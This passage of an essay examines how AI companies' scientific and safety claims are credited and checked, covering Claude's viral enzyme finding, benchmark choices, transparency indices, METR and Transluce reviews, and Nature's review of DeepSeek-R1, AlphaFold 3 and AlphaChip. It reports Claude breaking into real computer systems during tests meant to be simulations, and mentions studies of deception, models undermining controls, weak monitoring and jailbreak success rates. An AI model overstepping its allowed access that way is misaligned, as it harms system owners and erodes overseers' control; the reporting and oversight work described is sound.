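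Biologists already knew the enzyme, but Anthropic said Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and a partner gene beside it. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system in which repeated DNA separates short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target. Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested the new system might also be a way to edit genes.

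Some biologists thought this promised far too much. Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Japanese researchers found its repeats in a bacterium in 1987. Experiments published in 2007 showed that the repeats protect bacteria from viruses. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues did not show until 2012 that they could aim CRISPR's cutting enzyme at a DNA sequence of their choice.

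Anthropic's scientists have done some of this work. In laboratory tests, they found that the repeats are copied into distinct short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats are probably not just debris. But Constantin reports that the team had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs.

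Researchers could first purify the enzyme, mix it with the RNAs and see whether it makes DNA from them. They could then delete the enzyme, the partner gene or the repeats from the virus, one at a time, and compare how well each altered virus infects bacteria. If removing any one of them had the same effect, that would suggest they work together and give a clue to their purpose. To support the comparison with gene editing, the team would have to change the sequence of a repeat and show that the system then acted on a different, predictable stretch of DNA. Even that wouldn't show whether the system works in human cells. If all these experiments failed, the pattern would still be real, but it would interest few people outside the field.

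Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had a different objection, saying that his team had already found the pattern. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, as Recul reports. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), an Argentine news article, reports that the researchers who objected to the announcement say they have studied these structures since 2022. Mestre had not published the work, which was in his doctoral research. He had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems into a private Claude account.

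Mestre therefore wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his chats. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies learning from his conversations. Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought the search had more likely relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implied. Even so, he has said he will stop using Claude.

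Dated drafts of Mestre's thesis would show whether he described the same repeats and partner gene before September 2026, and Anthropic's training records would show whether his chats had reached the model. That may depend partly on his account settings, because in 2025 the company began asking users of its consumer accounts whether it could train on their conversations. If the drafts match and the chats never reached the model, the two groups found the same thing independently. Harrington's argument makes this more plausible, since several people are likely to find an easy pattern.

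By convention, credit usually goes to whoever makes a finding public first, so Anthropic could keep its priority even if Mestre noticed the pattern years earlier. But in that case, its statement that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the pattern would be wrong. The agent's literature search could not have found an unpublished thesis. A journal editor might well have asked one of the few specialists in these enzymes to referee the paper, and a specialist would have been more likely to know about the thesis.

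The word "autonomously" also raises a problem of credit. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", Recul reports. The agents chose which leads to follow, which Gustavo Sudre of King's College London regards as a real change, but people chose the enzyme family and the database and ran the laboratory tests. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, part of the trouble is that AI companies present their systems as making discoveries themselves, rather than as tools like a microscope. Narrowing 200,000 candidates to a handful is valuable, but it looks disappointing once the company has called it a discovery by Claude.

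### Is credit for AI a form of advertising?

The independent researcher Brandon Yates thinks companies gain commercially from this way of assigning credit. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (2026), he argues that they use scientific publications to generate hype before selling shares to the public. He also objects that scientists give a paid product free publicity when they name ChatGPT or Claude in a paper's methods or acknowledgements, and that the companies only have to wait for such mentions to accumulate. Yates has a personal interest in the subject, since he was criticized for not declaring his own use of AI to a journal.

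His argument fits the companies' announcements. OpenAI wrote that it released the Navier–Stokes result to report on its models' progress, and that it did not intend to claim the prize. Its August post described Astra as its next major model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) opened with the model's mathematical results. Headlines also simplify the credit in the companies' favour. Quanta Magazine's headline credited AI with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, although Fefferman gave his greatest praise in the article to two mathematicians in Madrid.

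Such publicity can also backfire. The August results led to a headline about research misconduct, and Anthropic lost at least one committed user because of the enzyme announcement. An announcement can promote a company and inform scientists at the same time, as drug companies' reports of successful trials do. A commercial motive is a reason to check the description of a result carefully, but it doesn't make the result less true.

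The argument is weaker for the declarations in researchers' own papers. Scientists have long named the makers of their microscopes, chemicals and software because other laboratories need this information to repeat the work. The information matters even more with AI, since a newer model may behave quite differently from the one in the paper. A declaration also warns readers about a possible source of errors, which makes it less effective as advertising. Yates suggests counting how often "ChatGPT" and "Claude" appear in papers across different fields. That would measure exposure, but we would also need evidence that the mentions lead more people to buy the products to show that they work as advertising.

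Yates wants people to use AI on as many problems as possible and wants humans to receive the praise, but he admits these goals may conflict. They need not conflict when a doctor uses a chatbot while developing a treatment, because the paper can list the doctor as an author and name the model and its version in the methods. Credit is harder to assign when the model produced the whole argument, since naming a human as the prover would be false. Even then, the company can name the people who set the problem and those whose ideas the model used. The Navier–Stokes announcement could have done this with one sentence about Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

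## Can outsiders check what companies report about their own models?

Mathematicians could check OpenAI's October proofs because a published proof contains all the evidence needed to check it. When a company reports that its new model scores 85% on a science test, or that the model is unlikely to deceive its users, outsiders have much less evidence to examine. The company owns the model, chooses the tests and settings, and decides which results to publish.

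Outsiders can't test some of the models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a model it calls Model 2, which it had kept for internal use and considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Companies can also withdraw a model that researchers are studying. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down its Codex programming models, which about a hundred academic papers had used. It kept them available to researchers after complaints.

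Claims about a released model's abilities are easier to check. Research groups such as Epoch AI run their own tests on new models, so they would probably notice a badly inflated score. They can't see how a company trained its model, how the model behaves inside the company, or which tests the company ran and didn't report.

### Benchmarks in launch posts

Companies used to establish that one model was better than another mainly in peer-reviewed papers, but now do so mostly in press releases and blog posts, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). The researchers studied 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in each model's main announcement, leaving out system cards and research papers, and found 231 benchmarks.

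Of these tests, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students, appeared in 47% of announcements, and the tenth most popular in about 25%. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only about one time in five. Coverage is a little better for broad tests of knowledge, since three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of this kind.

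Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and OpenAI created ten of these. A company may write a test because no good one exists, but it also decides what counts as success. Companies kept using some tests after outsiders found faults in them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark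 came after that report. A journal referee who knew of the problem could have asked the company to mention it.

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in these announcements more to tell a story about progress than as standard measurements. Their counts support the claim about measurement well. They have less evidence for the shift away from peer-reviewed papers, because their data cover only one year and cannot show how companies chose benchmarks before.

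Outsiders can't see the scores that companies leave out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, had published no score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions. Readers couldn't tell whether the developers had skipped the test or withheld a poor result.

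### How the choice of tests changes a ranking

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how much the selection matters. The company compared the model with competitors on several benchmarks, including the four below. The first two test programming and command-line use, and the others test science and mathematics.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-bench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
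|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 43.2% | 79.6% | 75.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 69.1% | 30.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 25.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

On the two programming tests, Claude averages 57.9%, ahead of o3 at 49.7% and Gemini at 44.3%. On the other two, o3 averages 86.1%, Gemini 83.0% and Claude 77.6%. If all four tests count equally, o3 beats Claude by 67.9% to 67.7%.

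Scores also depend on how a test is run. Anthropic gave a second set of scores for Claude, for which it made several attempts at each question and a separate scoring model picked the best. Claude then got 83.3% on GPQA Diamond and 90.0% on AIME 2025. The average of 86.7% would move it from last place to first on science and mathematics, though Anthropic gave no such scores for the other two models. Anthropic explained the method in a note and included the tests on which Claude did worse, so the announcement was fairly open. But a company could have published only the programming scores without reporting any inaccurate numbers.

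The pattern extends beyond those three models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten laboratories. Models that did well on one usually did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match, but about half of the variation in one score was unexplained by the other. Some laboratories leaned towards programming and others towards scientific reasoning, and DeepSeek switched from scientific reasoning to programming.

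A model's score also depends on the software around it, which controls what tools the model can use and how it recovers from mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this in its guidance on outside evaluations and wants evaluators to describe the set-up along with the result. In the system card for an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran the safety tests with the least reasoning users can select, because most people use the model that way. It ran the capability tests with the most reasoning, to find the upper limit. Each choice makes sense by itself, but together the results describe the model's safety in one setting and its capability in another.

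Academic researchers, unlike companies, usually don't have a commercial model to sell, but they often make their comparisons hard to check too. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examines 23 papers on methods for finding the cause of failures in large computer systems. Of the 21 papers whose published materials were accessible, none included enough data to recalculate all the main comparisons without running the methods again.

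### What companies withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models, using 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and whether outsiders could repeat the company's tests. The remaining 36 concern how people use the model and what effects it has.

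The marking is strict. For example, one question in the index is how a company acquires its training data. OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models mentions "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet", as well as information from partners, users and paid trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that this description earned no point. The word "including" leaves room for other sources, and a reader cannot tell how much data came from each.

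The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to the first edition's average of 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, but Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six points or fewer.

The drop in the average score exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. The researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. For six companies, the researchers also had to look for information themselves, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted a report, often with details it had never published before. Specific cases are better evidence of growing secrecy. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's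 *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect society. Ten of the 13 companies published nothing about the energy, carbon or water involved in building their models. Many published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests.

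If a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, it may get them right from memory. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation, but they can't search training data that the company keeps secret.

Releasing a model's weights, as Ghosh recommends, solves only part of this problem. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could earn a point for publishing a wrong figure.

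### What companies study about safety

The launch posts that Baack and colleagues read contained no benchmark for bias or for resistance to malicious instructions. Companies usually put such results in system cards and also publish a lot of separate safety research.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research by AI companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They included research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, which the usual databases of papers miss. They then used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. They credited each institution on a joint paper in proportion to its number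 of authors.

Safety and reliability were the subject of 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas in which released models could do harm. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with any of these areas. The percentages in the table are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

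| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Audits, disclosure and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
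| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

The companies devoted a clearly smaller share of their output than the universities did to medicine and misinformation, about twice the share to accuracy, and roughly the same share to persuasion, audits and copyright. So both groups neglected most of these subjects, which weakens the argument that commercial motives alone explain the gap. Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence, at both universities and companies, of people who worry mainly about future catastrophes.

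The figures probably understate what companies do, because the researchers left out system cards, where companies often report tests for invented facts and persuasion. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words. But system cards mostly describe tests run before a model's release. To find out whether a chatbot gives patients bad advice or makes lonely users dependent on it, researchers need records of real conversations. The companies that hold those records also have the most to lose from publishing what they find in them.

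### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some companies now ask outside organisations to examine their safety claims. The most active of these organisations is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR has since worked most extensively with Anthropic, which publishes long reports on the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe.

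Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. It breaks its argument into numbered claims, discusses its limitations and includes Claude's review of the assessment. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter, which affected its rating for chemical and biological weapons. This is more detail than most journal articles contain, but Anthropic both wrote and published the report.

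On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

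METR's reviewers read an internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they relied entirely on the internal report, and they describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

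METR took on this review before it gained much wider access to Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team has. Under the announced arrangement, the staff also get company computers and office space, and Anthropic has no right to veto their risk analysis. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes these terms.

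The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

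The access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic on specific points. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the risk from the July models was low. But METR thought these models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review most closely resembled journal peer review. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. This was similar to a referee's request for revisions, except that Anthropic had already published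 its report and readers could see the original objections.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also turn up mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. No outsider could have found the fourth incident independently, because only Anthropic had the records.

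In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards that accountants have to meet.

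Referees in a small scientific field often know the authors too, and METR's published criticisms suggest that it isn't simply protecting Anthropic. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced a similar programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company. OpenAI had argued a year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), that outside assessments help confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots.

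In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks from early December studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

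Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce may disclose that removals affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish results about unreleased models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or removals.

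Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine training, testing and use inside the company, and it too may explain publicly what limits it worked under.

OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest include disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually restrict how soon someone may move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI also approves individual staff members and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets, but it could also use this power to keep out a harsh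 critic. Apollo Research has a different conflict, because it has published several studies with OpenAI. Many journals would avoid using such a recent collaborator as a referee.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of what OpenAI had promised. Altman had said that outside evaluators would get "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. He also thinks the company is retreating from Altman's pledge of 12 September, and hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

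### How this compares with a journal's referees

The table compares an ordinary journal review with METR's October review of the misalignment rating and Transluce's pilot.

| | Journal review | METR's October review | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | The editor | Anthropic engaged METR | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| What can they see? | The manuscript and whatever data the authors supply | Anthropic's internal risk report | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |
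| Can they stop the company's claim from appearing? | They can advise the editor to reject it | No | No |
| Can the company limit what they publish? | Referees don't usually publish their reports themselves | Yes, by veto or removal, but Anthropic used neither | Yes, by asking for removals, and results on unreleased models stay private |

Journal referees are more independent, since authors neither choose them nor approve their reports, but they usually see far less. Although Nature's referees assessed DeepSeek's R1 model, a referee normally can't read a company's internal transcripts or test an unreleased model. For a claim such as "our monitoring would catch a model that misbehaves", access matters more than independence, because even a fully independent reviewer who sees only the company's summary can do little more than check whether it is consistent.

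A journal also has limited power over a company whose paper it rejects. The company can post the paper on its own website the same day, and the model may already be on sale. Referees can deny the company the journal's name, which matters to scientists but probably not to many customers. METR can't withhold approval in that way, but it can publish its disagreement under its own name, where customers and governments can read it.

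Outside checking only works if the assessors are free to publish. If Transluce finds that an unreleased OpenAI model deceives the staff who use it, Transluce can tell the board's committee but not the public under the current terms.

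## Are company findings more reliable when they go through a journal?

Several prominent papers by AI companies in Nature only partly support a common assumption among critics of company blogs, that a journal's referees would have caught the faults in a company's work. Referees made the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model much more informative. But Nature published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a model of proteins, even though a referee never got the code he asked for. It also published a Google paper on chip design that engineers were still disputing more than three years later.

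### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with weights anyone could download and described the training in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding it when it got them right, instead of showing it how a person would solve them.

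Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper on 17 September, with the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Eight referees assessed it, according to a Nature editorial.

The referees were concerned that some of the test questions might have been in R1's training data. In the revised paper, DeepSeek explains that it searched the data for runs of ten words that also appeared in test questions or solutions, and removed about six million mathematical texts. DeepSeek admitted that this method misses reworded questions, so it also tested R1 on a contest held after the model's release. R1 had scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME contest, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 79.2%. On the 2025 contest it scored about 75%, behind o1 at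 80%. That gap is less than one question out of 15, so it is weak evidence that R1 had memorised the earlier answers. The 2025 result is still more trustworthy than the 2024 one, because the questions cannot have been in R1's training data.

The referees also wanted more information about safety, which the January preprint hardly covered, so DeepSeek added a long safety report. Its staff wrote 1,120 test questions on subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was safe. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

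| Model | Unsafe answers to the plain questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 as downloaded | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter runs on DeepSeek's own service, so people who download R1 don't get it. The figures for the American models include any filters their makers use, so the fairest comparison is with Qwen, another Chinese model with open weights. With a jailbreak, R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as Qwen. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by the day Nature published the paper, Scientific American reports, so this warning came too late for many of them.

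The referees let through at least one generous description. The main text calls R1's built-in safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for plain questions but not for jailbreaks, where 86% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 30% of GPT-4o's. The main text warns that jailbreaks can work on R1, but the rates are only in the supplement.

DeepSeek also toned down language that made the model sound human. It now warns in the supplement that R1's use of "I" while reasoning may lead users to trust the model too much. The referees probably weren't responsible for every improvement, since DeepSeek had eight months to keep working on the paper.

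The referees could not determine whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, as some people at OpenAI reportedly suspected. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model had been trained on web pages that may contain AI-written text. The company did not publish the training data, so the referees could not check this. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure. He was more persuaded by other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work, which suggested that DeepSeek's method performs well without copied examples. Those laboratories could start in January because DeepSeek had posted a preprint and the model's weights.

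Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, thinks it is too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model. But he told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review, which lets others verify and improve the method (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

The revised paper still left out a lot. It describes the base model's training data as ordinary web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 index that scored companies on disclosure, quotes this passage and doesn't give DeepSeek the point for disclosing how it acquired its data. A description that Nature's referees accept can still fail a stricter test of openness.

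Peer review did not prevent simplified press coverage of DeepSeek's R1 model. In the supplement to its peer-reviewed paper, DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes trials on a smaller model and the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model. Scientific American nevertheless reported, just below its headline, that the company had made the model for $300,000.

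### AlphaFold 3's missing code

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, such as DNA or a drug. Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who refereed the paper, had asked for the code several times without getting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

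Dunbrack and other scientists sent Nature a protest letter six days later. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed it. They accused the journal of not enforcing its written policy on code, and argued that the paper disclosed about as much as an announcement on a company website would.

Google DeepMind offered a free web server in place of AlphaFold 3's code. Users could submit a protein and get a predicted shape, but at first the server could not predict how the protein would bind to a possible new drug, so they could not test one of the paper's most valuable claims. With the code and weights, a referee such as Dunbrack could have taken proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out after AlphaFold 3 was trained and checked the predictions against them. Without the code and weights, he could only judge whether the company's own tests sounded fair.

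DeepMind said at first that its AlphaFold 3 server balanced access for researchers against the company's commercial interests, according to Nature's news service, quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. Nature published the paper without the code, and its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give biosecurity as a reason, according to ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. The piece argues that the paper should have been a preprint, or even a blog post, until DeepMind released everything needed to reproduce it.

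Nature's editors defended the decision in an editorial that May. They pointed out that private companies pay for most of the world's research but never submit much of it to journals, and wanted to encourage them to submit more. This is a reasonable aim, since the paper gave readers a detailed description that a blog post might have left out. Baidu, ByteDance and the startup Chai Discovery used that description to build their own versions within months. But few university laboratories could afford to do the same, and a journal that waives its rules for a famous company makes its approval less valuable and departs from Merton's norm of universalism.

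Google DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, for non-commercial use only, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), a post to a mailing list for researchers. Scientists had to apply for the weights, and at first the company gave them only to academics. Public protest therefore got more from the company than the referee could, though drug companies still could not use the model.

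### Google's chip design paper

A computer chip contains large components called macros, such as blocks of memory. Engineers place them so that the wires stay short and the chip runs fast without using too much power. In June 2021 Google researchers reported in Nature that an AI system could do this in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human designers. The researchers released code for the system in January 2022.

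The first serious challenge came from inside Google, in a 2022 study known as "Stronger Baselines". It claimed that an older technique, simulated annealing, produced better layouts when properly set up. This technique makes small random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also accepts some changes for the worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a paper first posted in 2023 and later extended, points out that the internal study used a private version of Google's code, as well as different test chips and measures.

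That paper comes from a team at the University of California, San Diego, which had rebuilt missing parts of the method and published its own assessment in 2023. One member of the team, Andrew Kahng, had refereed the Nature paper and praised it in a commentary for the journal. He became doubtful only after trying to reproduce the results, and he later retracted the commentary.

In *The False Dawn* (2023), Igor Markov used both assessments to argue that Google's system was worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He also wrote that the Nature paper withheld most of the inputs and some essential steps. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip design software, so he had a commercial interest in the argument too.

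Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the San Diego team did not run the method as Nature described it, and that the team's 2023 paper had not been peer reviewed. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, they object that the team skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips, and used much less computing power. The pre-training objection is serious because Google designed the system to improve with practice. But Google did not release a pre-trained version until 2024. The San Diego team then tested that version too, and has put its data and scripts online so that others can rerun its comparisons.

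In September 2023 Nature added a note to Google's AlphaChip paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the journal's editors were investigating. Nature also released the referees' reports, according to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Google says the investigation found "entirely in our favor", Data Center Dynamics reports, while Markov, one of the critics, maintains that the major concerns remain unanswered.

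The addendum disclosed that Google's system had started from a rough layout, using coordinates from commercial design software. Readers of the 2021 paper therefore could not tell how much of the result was the AI system's own work. The authors added an experiment to show that the starting layout made little difference. A reader commenting on an article by the journalist Halper in Communications of the ACM objected that the experiment covered only one test case, which the original paper had not used.

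Google's best evidence is that it uses the system. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip placed parts of three versions of the company's AI chips and handled more of the layout each time. A company is unlikely to keep using a tool that makes its chips worse. But this doesn't show that the system beats commercial software on the same chip, and the commenter wished Google had published results on public test cases.

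A referee could have asked in 2021 where the starting layout came from, but even a careful reading of the paper would not have shown whether the AI system or simulated annealing places macros better. Finding out required running both on the same chips with comparable computing power, and the two sides still disagree about whether anyone has done that fairly.

### Two committees, the same papers

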